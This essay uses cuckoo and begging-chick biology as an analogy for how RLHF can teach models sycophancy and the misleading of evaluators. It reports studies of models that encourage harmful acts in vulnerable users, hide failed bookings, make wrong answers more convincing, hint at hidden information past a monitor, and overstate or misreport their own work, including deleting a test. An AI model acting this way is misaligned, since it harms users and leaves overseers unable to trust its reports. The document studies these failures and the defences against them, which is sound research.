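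Without any profile, conversation about personal matters still raised inappropriate agreement by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when it came from a different person.

The models also agreed more with users who seemed less open to disagreement. When given no profile, they agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who showed little openness and 14.0% of messages from users who showed a lot. Human raters may have encouraged this, since they favoured agreement more strongly in the preference data when the user was less open.

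Banded mongoose pups similarly beg more to adults that respond more. The profile result is consistent with the prediction that models adjust their signals to their receivers, but it doesn't show that training on approval causes this. The parameters didn't change during the test, and a model might have learned from ordinary examples of helpful writing to treat a profile as a request to adapt its answer to the person.

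### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

The Meta study also gives the most detailed recent comparison between models. With no profile or earlier conversation, rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across 14 models, so training on human feedback evidently doesn't make every model highly sycophantic. The team wrote every message to provoke inappropriate agreement, so the rates don't measure how often people encounter it in everyday use. The models, which included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, were no longer the newest when the study came out in October.

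Developers' own reports on later models give less information. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 described sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. It also reported a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Reducing agreement can evidently go too far, so a test that counts only unwarranted agreement could make an overly critical model look better than it is.

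After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks. The safety and alignment sections of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) have headings for hallucination, deception in coding and respect for restrictions, but none for sycophancy. OpenAI may still be testing for it, but without a heading, progress is harder to follow from one model to the next.

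Newer models are also better at recognising tests. The main example in cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) is Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated audits of its behaviour, and in 43% of transcripts found signs that it was treating the situation as a test and letting this influence a substantive choice, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. The audits covered much more than sycophancy, and cheema points out that Anthropic says little about how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model might therefore be less frank with its users than a low rate of sycophancy in an audit suggests.

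## Misleading and targeting the people who give feedback

A sycophantic answer gives raters something they already like. Training on approval could also make a model's mistakes harder to find, so that raters who try to judge correctness are wrong more often. And it could change the people who give feedback, so that they come to want what the model offers.

These last two problems would be harder to correct than sycophancy. A penalty like the one Shapira and colleagues propose doesn't help if a model's errors fool everybody who checks them, because nobody would know which answers to penalise. And if people's wishes have changed, a developer has to decide whether to follow the old wishes or the new ones.

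### Changing what people want

Most training methods assume that a person's preferences stay the same. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied what happens without that assumption. In their model, θ is everything about a person that affects how they rate an outcome, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action a changes the world from state s to state s′ and may also change θ. The reward for the same event, R_θ(s, a, s′), then depends on which version of the person rates it.

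Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first Bob dislikes such material and rates it −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, who rates each further helping +100. If doing nothing scores zero, a system that shows him conspiracy theories at every one of H steps earns

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2).

The total is positive over three or more steps, so a system that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will turn him into a conspiracy theorist, an outcome he would have objected to at the start.

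Relying on Bob's original ratings protects him if he begins as a sceptic, but if he begins as a believer, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories. He would have returned to scepticism if the system had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in" and argue that it could happen when developers fit a reward model once and then use it to train a system. For example, a therapy client might at first approve of his own unhealthy habits of thought. A chatbot trained on those initial preferences might encourage the habits long after he would have begun to question them.

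The paper compares eight ways of defining a good outcome when preferences can change. Some of them reward influence that people might reasonably object to, and others are so cautious that the system often does best by doing nothing. We can't tell from the mathematics which influence is acceptable, because the same numbers could apply to a system that gets Bob to enjoy exercise.

This is an argument about incentives, not evidence that chatbots change people's preferences. Bob's system benefits only over three or more steps, whereas much RLHF scores one answer at a time. But Carroll and colleagues show that shorter horizons can create incentives for other kinds of influence. Research on begging offers little guidance here, because the cuckoo playbacks measured how much the hosts fed, not whether begging changes the rules they follow when feeding.

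### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on approval makes errors harder to find. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), then argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on tests they wrote. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

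The researchers trained the question-answering model with two different reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. Passing those tests correlated more strongly with the students' later verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49), and nearly as strongly as the students' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

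| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' errors, before and after training | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

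Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. After training with the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. They tried at least as hard, since they used the full three minutes before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

Before training, a wrong answer often came with irrelevant evidence or a self-contradictory argument. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent, and the evidence was more convincing even when the model had invented it. Before training, wrong programs usually failed the first test a student wrote. Afterwards, some passed all three to five of the student's tests. The programs were also harder to read, so students relied more on their tests.

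The students checked programs the same way as before, but training had moved the programs towards errors that those checks miss, much as a cuckoo's call exploits how warblers normally judge a brood's need. For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their errors misled evaluators far less often.

### A failed replication

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on this work and found serious faults in the training, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, published in ICLR Blogposts (ICLR is a machine-learning conference). The code cut each story to its first 482 tokens before giving it to the model. In about 86–88% of the examples, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to identify the right answer. The reward model received none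 of the story, so it could reward only arguments that sounded right.

The model seems to have stopped basing its answers on the questions. In repeated runs, about 98% of its answers were the same letter, either A or B depending on the run.

The team then repeated the Chatbot Arena version of the training with three changes. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, used a newer model that could read that much text, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed at about 50%. When the team removed most of the story again but kept the other two changes, the model learned little, although its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

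Wen's team told the critics that the missing information was deliberate, because real evaluators can't check everything either. That is true of some evaluators, but the published paper presents the training as standard RLHF and doesn't mention that information was cut. A developer who noticed that a model couldn't see the text it was answering questions about would fix the problem.

The replication greatly weakens the question-answering result as evidence about ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll didn't repeat the human study, though, so the replication doesn't show that the evaluators were right. The programming result has held up better, but nobody has retested it. The original study's code cut off about a third of the programming problems, and its limit on answer length may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. The rise in errors was also barely significant (P = 0.049),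 with only ten students taking part.

Together, the two studies fit the argument from begging fairly well. Its second premise, that the evaluator cannot see what it cares about, was true of the first setup, where neither the model nor the reward model had the story and training could only make the arguments more persuasive. The premise was much less true of the second setup, where both had the story and being right became the better way to earn reward. But because both were given the story at once, the experiment can't separate the effect of a better-informed evaluator from that of a better-informed model.

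*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern with different measures. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating for satisfaction, a 48% increase. In a marketplace scenario, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and "paltering" (misleading people with literally true statements). These counts of misleading language don't show how many people would have believed it.

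### Harmful answers for the few who reward them

Users rate their own conversations, while paid raters usually rate a stranger's, and what a user writes may reveal how they will respond. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what a model learns when its reward comes from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

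A language model, rather than real people, played the users and rated the answers of a second model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the second model towards highly rated answers and away from poorly rated ones, then collected new conversations. They used four settings.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
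|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a user's wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To report a successful booking, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as smoking | The user going ahead and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

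The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the original model rarely behaved this way outside the advice setting. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, learned similar behaviour.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made most users reward good advice, while only 2% rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. The descriptions of that 2% suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in these users and advised everyone else appropriately. It gave different advice to two users whose descriptions differed only in these traits.

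A made-up example shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose that harmful encouragement gains one point with a vulnerable user and loses one point with anybody else. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a model that encourages everyone loses 0.96 points per user on average, so training discourages it. A model that encourages only the vulnerable users gains 0.02 points per user, so training favours it. Even a model that encourages only 80% of the vulnerable users gains on average, as long as it also encourages fewer than about 1.6% of the others.

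Targeting also makes the harm harder to detect. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a developer who tests the model with 100 randomly chosen users has about a 13% chance of including no vulnerable ones, and otherwise will probably include only two or three. In the experiment, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

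Williams and colleagues also had the trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. With vulnerable users, the model usually justified harmful advice as good for them, sometimes by misreading their situation. The researchers had trained the model only on its answers, so this training had evidently changed its written reasoning too. But written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so it is weak evidence about why the model gave the advice.

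### Safeguards that backfired

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm while still training on user ratings. One was to mix in examples from existing safety datasets. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce harmful advice in the therapy setting. They did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the safeguard was working.

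The other approach was to have a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried guiding it with a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best across the four settings.

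In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from reporting that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, it more often tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather. A user would eventually discover a missing ticket, but might never realise that the weather wasn't the real reason the model discouraged the trip.

The filters failed for different reasons in different settings. In the therapy and political settings, they removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model learned from borderline ones that they let through. In the booking and advice settings, the filter often didn't recognise the subtler behaviour as harmful. Filters are evaluators too, and training favoured the behaviour they missed.

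### The limits of simulated users

The experiment shows what training can do with a certain pattern of ratings, but it doesn't measure how many real users rate answers that way. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic, because users who took the harmful step always had a good experience. They argue, plausibly, that the therapy result needs only a small minority of users to reward harmful encouragement.

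Simulated users may also be easier to learn from than real ones. A language model playing a gullible client probably reacts to encouragement in much the same way every time, whereas real people may rate answers rarely, or for reasons unrelated to the advice. Feedback from a 2% minority might then be too weak a signal for the model to learn from. The descriptions also made the vulnerable users easy to identify, although the researchers report that the exact wording of the cue didn't matter.

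Evidence from commercial systems gives the simulations some support. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll doubt that ordinary RLHF with paid raters produces much deception, but they accept that training on user ratings has produced such behaviour in commercial systems. The GPT-4o update is the best-known possible example, though OpenAI never isolated the effect of the ratings. Paid raters are harder to target because a model usually has no information about them and can exploit only weaknesses that most of them share. Raters who hold the conversations themselves, as Anthropic's crowd workers did for HH-RLHF, are closer to users in this respect.

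### Ratings that depend on the moment

In the cases so far, what the model wrote caused the raters' errors. Raters' judgements can also be unstable for reasons unrelated to the model, and training treats the resulting errors as real preferences.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice. In a fifth of the trials, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as though they had picked it. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and many praised the answer they had rejected. The participants also agreed with the existing labels for the same kind of data only 56% of the time, not much better than chance.

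The missed swaps suggest that asking raters to justify their choices won't reveal mistakes in the records. They are weaker evidence that the original choices were arbitrary. The participants were reading unfamiliar text, and the page didn't show the two answers side by side, so someone could have chosen carefully and then forgotten the wording. Some explanations did match the answer that the person had originally chosen.

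Replacing the raters with language models didn't solve the problem. Wu falsely told 15 models, without pressuring them, that they had picked the other answer. Nine models almost never accepted the claim, but some of them seemed only to be checking their own earlier explanation. Without that explanation, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When the experimenter described a model's choice correctly but pressed it to change its answer, the typical model did so 91% of the time.

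To see how much mistaken labels matter, Wu reversed some of them at random and trained reward models on the results. Reversing about a sixth of the labels halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers in a small reward model. In a larger one, the gap halved when about a third were reversed. But reversing 10% lowered accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher, by only 0.9 points.

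A short calculation explains how the gap can shrink while accuracy hardly changes. Suppose raters prefer one answer 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of one point. If a fifth of the labels are reversed, the recorded share falls to

0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.2 ≈ 0.64,

and the gap falls to about 0.57. The same answer still comes out ahead, so accuracy looks normal, but the reward model distinguishes less sharply between good and bad answers. Close comparisons suffer most. Reversing the 30% of labels with the narrowest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the widest left most of it intact.

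Random mistakes of this kind add noise to the reward but don't bias it. Mistakes that raters share are more dangerous. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters' working conditions could cause them. For example, people who spend their days labelling distressing material might begin to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional reassurance.

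More ratings would not remove such a bias, or a shared taste for agreement. When raters make similar errors, averages are also less precise than they appear. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 ratings are about as informative as ten independent ones.

This remains a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose ways to test it but have no rating data, and they note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation rather than from comparing answers. If the hypothesis is correct, it would affect how we interpret any measured bias. For example, a developer might attribute raters' preference for reassurance to human nature when it came from the strain of their work.

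### Research reports that overstated their results

Recent models have also misled people about their own work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing time each and asked them to invent a new training method. The best comparison was a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after allowing for the extra time it took, and Fable's didn't improve performance.

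Their reports gave a better impression. Both models had rerun almost identical training, which makes a high score by chance more likely. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Both models wrote in their working notes that this would inflate the scores. Fable's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

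The reports described the new methods in detail but barely mentioned that the methods resembled earlier work and had little effect. Owen and Bye note that the claims weren't directly false, and they leave open whether the models were cheating, confused or just inconsistent. The reports would still have misled a reader, and the researchers found the problems only by checking the underlying records.

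Other tests of coding agents (models that write and run software by themselves) suggest that the problem isn't limited to two reports. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of files. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent skipped some files, and in about four-fifths of those runs it didn't tell the user. When an agent misled the user in this way, it missed planted defects almost twice as often as when it opened every file.

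Serious cases seem much rarer in everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2%. In one, an agent deleted a test that it couldn't convert, then announced that it had converted the set. The two rates aren't comparable, because NolanSmyth and colleagues counted any failure to disclose skipped files in tasks designed to reveal it, while Zhang counted only severe cases in ordinary work.

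None of these three studies shows that training on human approval caused the behaviour. Current models also train on tasks with automatic checks, and they could learn from those tasks to present incomplete work as finished. The studies do show that evaluators who read only the final report can be badly misinformed about what the best recent models have done.

### Testing the predictions from begging

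The evidence is clearest for the prediction that models fit their signals to receivers who respond. The model that Williams and colleagues trained could distinguish vulnerable users from others, received more reward when it misled them, and misled them selectively, just as mongoose pups beg more to adults that respond more. But the users were simulated, and no published experiment has shown that training with real users has the same effect.

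The evidence for the prediction that approval rises faster than correctness is more mixed. The programming study by Wen and colleagues supports it for one small model and ten evaluators. The repaired question-answering experiment shows that correctness can rise a great deal, but nobody measured how much human approval rose with it, so the result could fit the prediction or refute it.

Testing the prediction that behaviour reflects past reward more than the truth requires an experiment that varies both. Wen and colleagues varied the reward and found that it made a large difference, but they didn't compare this with the effect of changing the correct answer. In the booking experiment, every booking failed, so we can't tell whether the trained model's reports of success still depended on the facts. A better test would include some bookings that succeeded.

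None of these experiments trained models both with and without rivals, so the prediction that competition lowers honesty remains untested. The prediction that honesty returns slowly once false signals are no longer rewarded more than honest ones is also untested. When Williams and colleagues added safety data, users kept rewarding the harmful answers, so the experiment measured how well the data counteracted that reward, not how the model would have behaved without it.

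## Which countermeasures carry over from parents to evaluators

A parent bird could protect itself from exaggerated begging in several ways, and a few host species abandon or remove cuckoo chicks. Each of these defences has a counterpart in AI training. The counterpart's effectiveness depends mainly on how often the model already answers honestly and how many of its false answers the evaluator can detect.

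### Ignoring exaggeration

If a parent gave no extra food for extra begging, chicks would gain nothing by exaggerating. The counterpart in AI training is a reward that doesn't increase with flattery or unwarranted confidence. Developers can move towards such a reward by changing the ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative raters, then checking how ratings differ between valid and invalid claims and reweighting the data so that agreeing with users doesn't score higher than correcting them when they need it.

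Ignoring strong begging didn't quieten hungry sparrows, because they hardly ever begged weakly and so couldn't learn that weak begging would get them fed. A model doesn't get hungry, but it has a similar problem if it rarely gives honest answers. Suppose honest answers score Δ points more than false ones. From the formula that Shapira and colleagues use, training changes the share of honest answers from p to p′, where

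p′ / (1 − p′) = e^(βΔ) × p / (1 − p),

and β is the optimisation pressure. If βΔ is 1, training multiplies the odds of an honest answer by e, or about 2.72. As with sycophancy, the effect depends heavily on the starting point.

| Honest answers before training | After training with βΔ = 1 | βΔ needed to reach 50% | Chance that 16 answers include an honest one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 0 | Over 99.9% |
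| 10% | 23% | 2.2 | 81% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 4.6 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 6.9 | 1.6% |

The same advantage that raises one model's share of honest answers from 50% to 73% raises another's from 0.1% to only 0.27%. Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes training takes every possible answer into account, while in practice a model learns from the answers it writes. If it writes 16 answers to a prompt and only one in 1,000 of its answers is honest, there will usually be no honest answer to reward.

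Ignoring exaggeration does even less, because honest and false answers then score the same (Δ = 0). Training on approval therefore leaves the odds of honesty unchanged from the base policy. That is good enough if the model was already honest, but it can't make a dishonest model honest.

### Responding early to modest signals

When Grodzinski and colleagues fed sparrow chicks whatever their posture, the chicks became full, begged weakly and learned that weak begging also brought food. A developer can't copy this method directly because approval doesn't satiate a model, so rewarding every answer, true or false, wouldn't train it to change.

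The principle that a learner needs some experience of being rewarded for honesty still carries over. Developers can provide that experience by having people write honest answers for the model to imitate before training it on a reward. If imitation raised the share of honest answers from 0.1% to 10%, the reward advantage in the table would then raise it to 23%, compared with 0.27% without the imitation. If the developers repeated the reward training, starting each round from the latest model, honest answers would pass 50% after three rounds instead of seven.

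Rewarding partial steps toward candor could also help. A model that never admits ignorance may sometimes write "probably". If evaluators rewarded that more than a flat assertion, more candid answers might become common enough for them to reward too.

Williams and colleagues suggest that their model learned harmful behaviour so quickly because the training algorithm was good at picking up subtle changes to harmless answers that raised the ratings. Their experiment suggests that such small changes can take a model a long way, so a rare behaviour is hardest to teach when no intermediate behaviour earns any reward. The experiment didn't address whether honesty can spread through small steps as quickly as manipulation did.

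### Cues that are hard to fake

The superb fairy-wren, a small Australian songbird, can check whether a chick makes a particular sound. Discover's *Fairy wrens teach secret passwords to their unborn chicks* reports that the biologist Colombelli-Negrel recorded 15 nests around the clock. From the ninth day of incubation until hatching, the birds called to their eggs about once every four minutes with a two-second, 19-element trill. After hatching, the chicks' begging calls contained a single note from that trill. The note differed a lot between broods, so it could serve as a family password.

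Other features of a begging call are easier to imitate. The Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo usually grows up in fairy-wren nests and sounds like a fairy-wren chick. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* reports that when researchers moved newly hatched cuckoos to buff-rumped thornbill nests, the cuckoos changed the length and frequency range of their calls until the calls closely resembled those of thornbill chicks. A host that relied on those features would be relying on a cue the cuckoo could adjust within a few weeks.

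Appearance can also mislead. In *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system*, Attisano, Sato and colleagues (2018) studied the fan-tailed gerygone, a small warbler of New Caledonia. Shining bronze-cuckoos lay their eggs in its nests. Some gerygone chicks have bright skin and others dark, occasionally in the same nest. The team photographed newly hatched chicks in visible and ultraviolet light and used a model of bird vision to estimate how the parents would see them. The bright and dark gerygone chicks differed more from each other than either did from the cuckoo chicks. Yet the parents could tell their own chicks from cuckoos, so they may also use smell, sound or some combination of cues.

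In training, the closest equivalent to a password is an outcome software can check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a proof checker accepts a proof. A confident tone won't get a wrong proof past the checker. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a reward based on such a check favours agreement with the user, the developer has specified the check badly, whereas the same bias in a reward learned from ratings may accurately reflect what raters prefer.

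However, badly specified checks are easy to write. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, and the only test is the list 1, 2, 3. A program that always returns the last number passes, and so does one that always returns 3. *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), describes a larger version of the same trick, in which a model that can see the tests can write code that recognises each test's input and returns the expected output without solving the problem.

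Adding tests helps less than it would if a program's errors were unrelated to the tests. If they were unrelated, two random tests would have a 10% chance of exposing a program that fails on 5% of inputs, and 34 would have an 83% chance. But training on a fixed set of tests favours programs whose errors fall outside it, as may have happened when Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. Developers can guard against this by keeping some tests out of training and hidden from the model.

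This defence carries over better than the others that birds use, but only to tasks with a reliable check. It doesn't carry over to advice about a marriage, for example, because no test can establish whether the advice was too flattering.

### Penalties for false signals

In the trade-off models, begging stays honest if a full chick would lose more by begging than it gained. A parent can't easily impose that loss, because it would have to know which chicks were full, and then it wouldn't need to rely on begging. Evaluators can impose it more easily, because they can check some answers thoroughly and set the penalty as high as they like.

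Suppose a false answer gains g points if evaluators miss it and loses P points if they catch it, which they do with probability d. Honest answers score zero, except that evaluators wrongly penalise a fraction f of them by P. If d is greater than f, honesty pays better when

P > g(1 − d) / (d − f).

A severe penalty can make up for rare detection, but only if evaluators penalise false answers more often than honest ones. With g at 1 and d at 10%, as in the earlier example, the penalty must exceed 9 points, or 18 if evaluators also wrongly penalise 5% of honest answers. If they wrongly penalise 10%, no penalty is large enough, because honest answers are then as likely to incur it as false ones.

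Farquhar and colleagues showed how a model can avoid a penalty while continuing the penalised behaviour. Their model first rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers designed the artificial data so that nationality always matched the right decision, while cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. A second model read the rewritten text and penalised any discussion of nationality.

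After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model incurred almost no penalties but made better decisions than it could have without knowing the applicant's nationality. It had learned to hint at nationality through tone. One applicant was a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. When the application said she was Welsh, which made acceptance the right decision, the rewritten text described her debt-to-income ratio as very low. When an otherwise identical application said she was English, the text stressed how little disposable income she had.

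One experiment suggests that the penalty did not cause this concealment. The team reversed the sign of the penalty by mistake, so the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model still hinted at it instead of stating it. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality, so it rarely wrote anything that could earn the reward. On this account, open mentions were too rare for training to reinforce, as honest answers are when a model gives only one in 1,000.

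The monitor's failure matters whatever caused the hinting, because it could penalise only what it recognised. The penalty on agreement that Shapira and colleagues propose has the same limitation. Penalties therefore carry over for answers that evaluators can recognise and later confirm to be false, such as invented quotations, but offer little protection against misleading emphasis.

### Limiting the response

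An adult can also respond less steeply to begging. In the earlier mongoose calculation, a pup begs in proportion to the square of the adult's responsiveness, so an adult half as responsive would receive a quarter as much begging. But the adult would also do less for a pup in great need.

In training, developers can limit the response by strengthening the drift penalty, stopping earlier or choosing the best of fewer answers. The reason to do so is over-optimisation. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) summarises a study in which Gao and colleagues trained models against an imperfect reward model and judged the results with a more trustworthy one. As they optimised harder, true performance improved at first and then declined.

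A calculation with invented figures shows what developers gain and lose by reducing the pressure. Each row compares one kind of answer with all the others.

| Kind of answer | Score above other answers | Before training | After training, β = 0.5 | After training, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 1 point | 10% | 15% | 23% |
| Flattering | 1 point | 10% | 15% | 23% |
| Nonsense that the reward model badly overrates | 8 points | 0.1% | 5% | 75% |

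Halving the pressure reduces flattery, but it gives up just as much of the improvement in usefulness. The benefit is large only in the last row, where a rare answer with an extreme score would otherwise dominate. Limiting the response therefore protects well against a reward model's largest errors but poorly against ordinary sycophancy, where the unwanted answers score only a little too high.

### Rejecting the signaller

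Many host species throw out foreign eggs but often feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like their own. Biologists long thought that hosts never rejected chicks. In 2003, Langmore, Hunt and Kilner, in *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection*, reported that superb fairy-wrens do. The wrens abandoned 40% of nests with a lone Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chick, and every nest with a lone chick of the shining bronze-cuckoo, which only occasionally parasitises them. They never abandoned broods of their own. According to Science News' *At last, a bird that nails killer chicks*, the abandoned cuckoo starves while the mother starts another nest.

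The wrens sometimes mistakenly abandon their own chick when it is the only one left. A lone chick is one of the triggers for abandonment, because a young cuckoo removes its nestmates. The cuckoo can't disguise this cue, but hunger, disease or a predator could also leave a single wren chick. *Flexible cuckoo chick-rejection rules in the superb fairy-wren* (Langmore, Cockburn and colleagues, 2009) combined 20 years of observations with experiments that swapped chicks between nests or reduced the size of broods. Experienced mothers were better than first-time breeders at keeping their own chick and abandoning a cuckoo. Mothers also abandoned lone chicks more readily when more adult cuckoos were around.

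Whether a mother should abandon a lone chick depends on the risk of parasitism, so a chick worth keeping in a year with few cuckoos can be worth abandoning in a year with many. Suppose raising the chick is worth 1 to the mother if it is hers and 0 if it is a cuckoo, and starting again is worth 0.6. If the probability that the chick is a cuckoo is q, staying is worth 1 − q on average, so she should leave when q exceeds 40%.

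Some gerygones lose less than fairy-wrens do when they reject cuckoo chicks. Grim (2011), in *Ejecting chick cheats*, reviews two studies in which Australian gerygones picked up live cuckoo chicks in their bills and removed them from the nest. One study recorded some mistaken removals, while the other, which was small, recorded none. In New Caledonia, Attisano and colleagues found cuckoo eggs in 30 of 190 fan-tailed gerygone nests. The parents removed the cuckoo chicks, usually within 24 hours of hatching, but never their own. They saved their brood because they acted before the cuckoo could push out its nestmates. A fairy-wren usually acts after its brood is dead, which is why *The coevolutionary arms race between Horsfield's Bronze-Cuckoos and Superb Fairy-wrens* describes rejecting chicks as the defence in which parents lose the most.

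Chick rejection nevertheless seems to be uncommon. Attisano (2026) writes that direct evidence of it comes only from Oceania, and that hosts elsewhere accept cuckoo chicks or reject them only once they have left the nest. Grim suspects that researchers have missed some cases, because observation in many studies ended before the chicks fledged and because parents may discriminate subtly, for example by bringing a cuckoo less or worse food.

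Arnon Lotem proposed that hosts rarely reject cuckoo chicks because learning to recognise chicks is dangerous. If a cuckoo killed a bird's first brood and the bird learned from the cuckoo what its young look like, it would reject its real chicks for the rest of its life. Learning to recognise eggs is safer, because the bird's own eggs are still in the nest beside the cuckoo's. Grim doubts that this explains much, since many first-time breeders already reject foreign eggs, apparently without needing to learn. But a detector of dishonest answers that learns from examples does face this danger. If the examples labelled honest are dishonest answers that fooled the raters, the detector will learn to prefer the wrong answers.

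A developer can reject a whole model by refusing to release it or by withdrawing it, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. A mistaken rejection is less serious than it is for a bird, because the developer can store the model, test it again and release it later, whereas an abandoned chick dies. The decision is also less clear-cut. A host gains nothing by feeding a cuckoo, but a model that sometimes misleads may still be useful and correctable, more like a parent's own chick that exaggerates its need.

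The greater danger is that rejection favours better disguises. Bronze-cuckoo chicks probably came to resemble their hosts' chicks because hosts rejected those that didn't. Developers can produce the same effect by training a model on the test they use to reject models. Suppose that 20 of 100 candidate models are misleading, and that a test rejects 18 of them along with 4 of the 80 honest ones. Only 2 of the 78 models that pass are misleading, or about 3%. If the models were trained against the test and it then caught only 4 of the 20, 16 of the 92 that passed would be misleading, or about 17%, close to the 20% with no test.

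Rejection carries over to models if developers don't use the same tests in training. Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent that earns money by sending malicious emails. A scanner that reads outgoing code would catch this, but if the developer also used the scanner as a training signal, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner no longer recognised it. Rejecting single conversations carries the same risk, and the filters that Williams and colleagues tried sometimes left subtler manipulation in place.

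### Rating answers after the consequences

A parent can't take a meal back after finding that another chick needed it more, but an evaluator can wait to see how an answer turns out before rating it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed training models on ratings people give with hindsight. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and might expose people to harm, so the method simulates the consequences.

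In the main experiment, a chatbot advised a customer who was choosing between three products. The chatbot could see every product's features, while the customer could see only some of the information. The customer also had a particular requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. A larger language model played the customer and decided what to buy. In ordinary training, the simulated customer rated the service immediately. In the hindsight version, it gave its rating after learning whether the product met the requirement.

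The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as the chatbot can't influence its errors. For example, a customer might immediately rate a false claim that a television has 8K resolution a 5, but lower the rating to 1 after learning the truth. Admitting that none of the televisions has 8K resolution earns a 3 either way, so the false claim scores higher on immediate ratings. If the simulation reveals the truth only 60% of the time and otherwise leaves the customer satisfied, the false claim earns an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6, which is less than the 3 for the honest answer.

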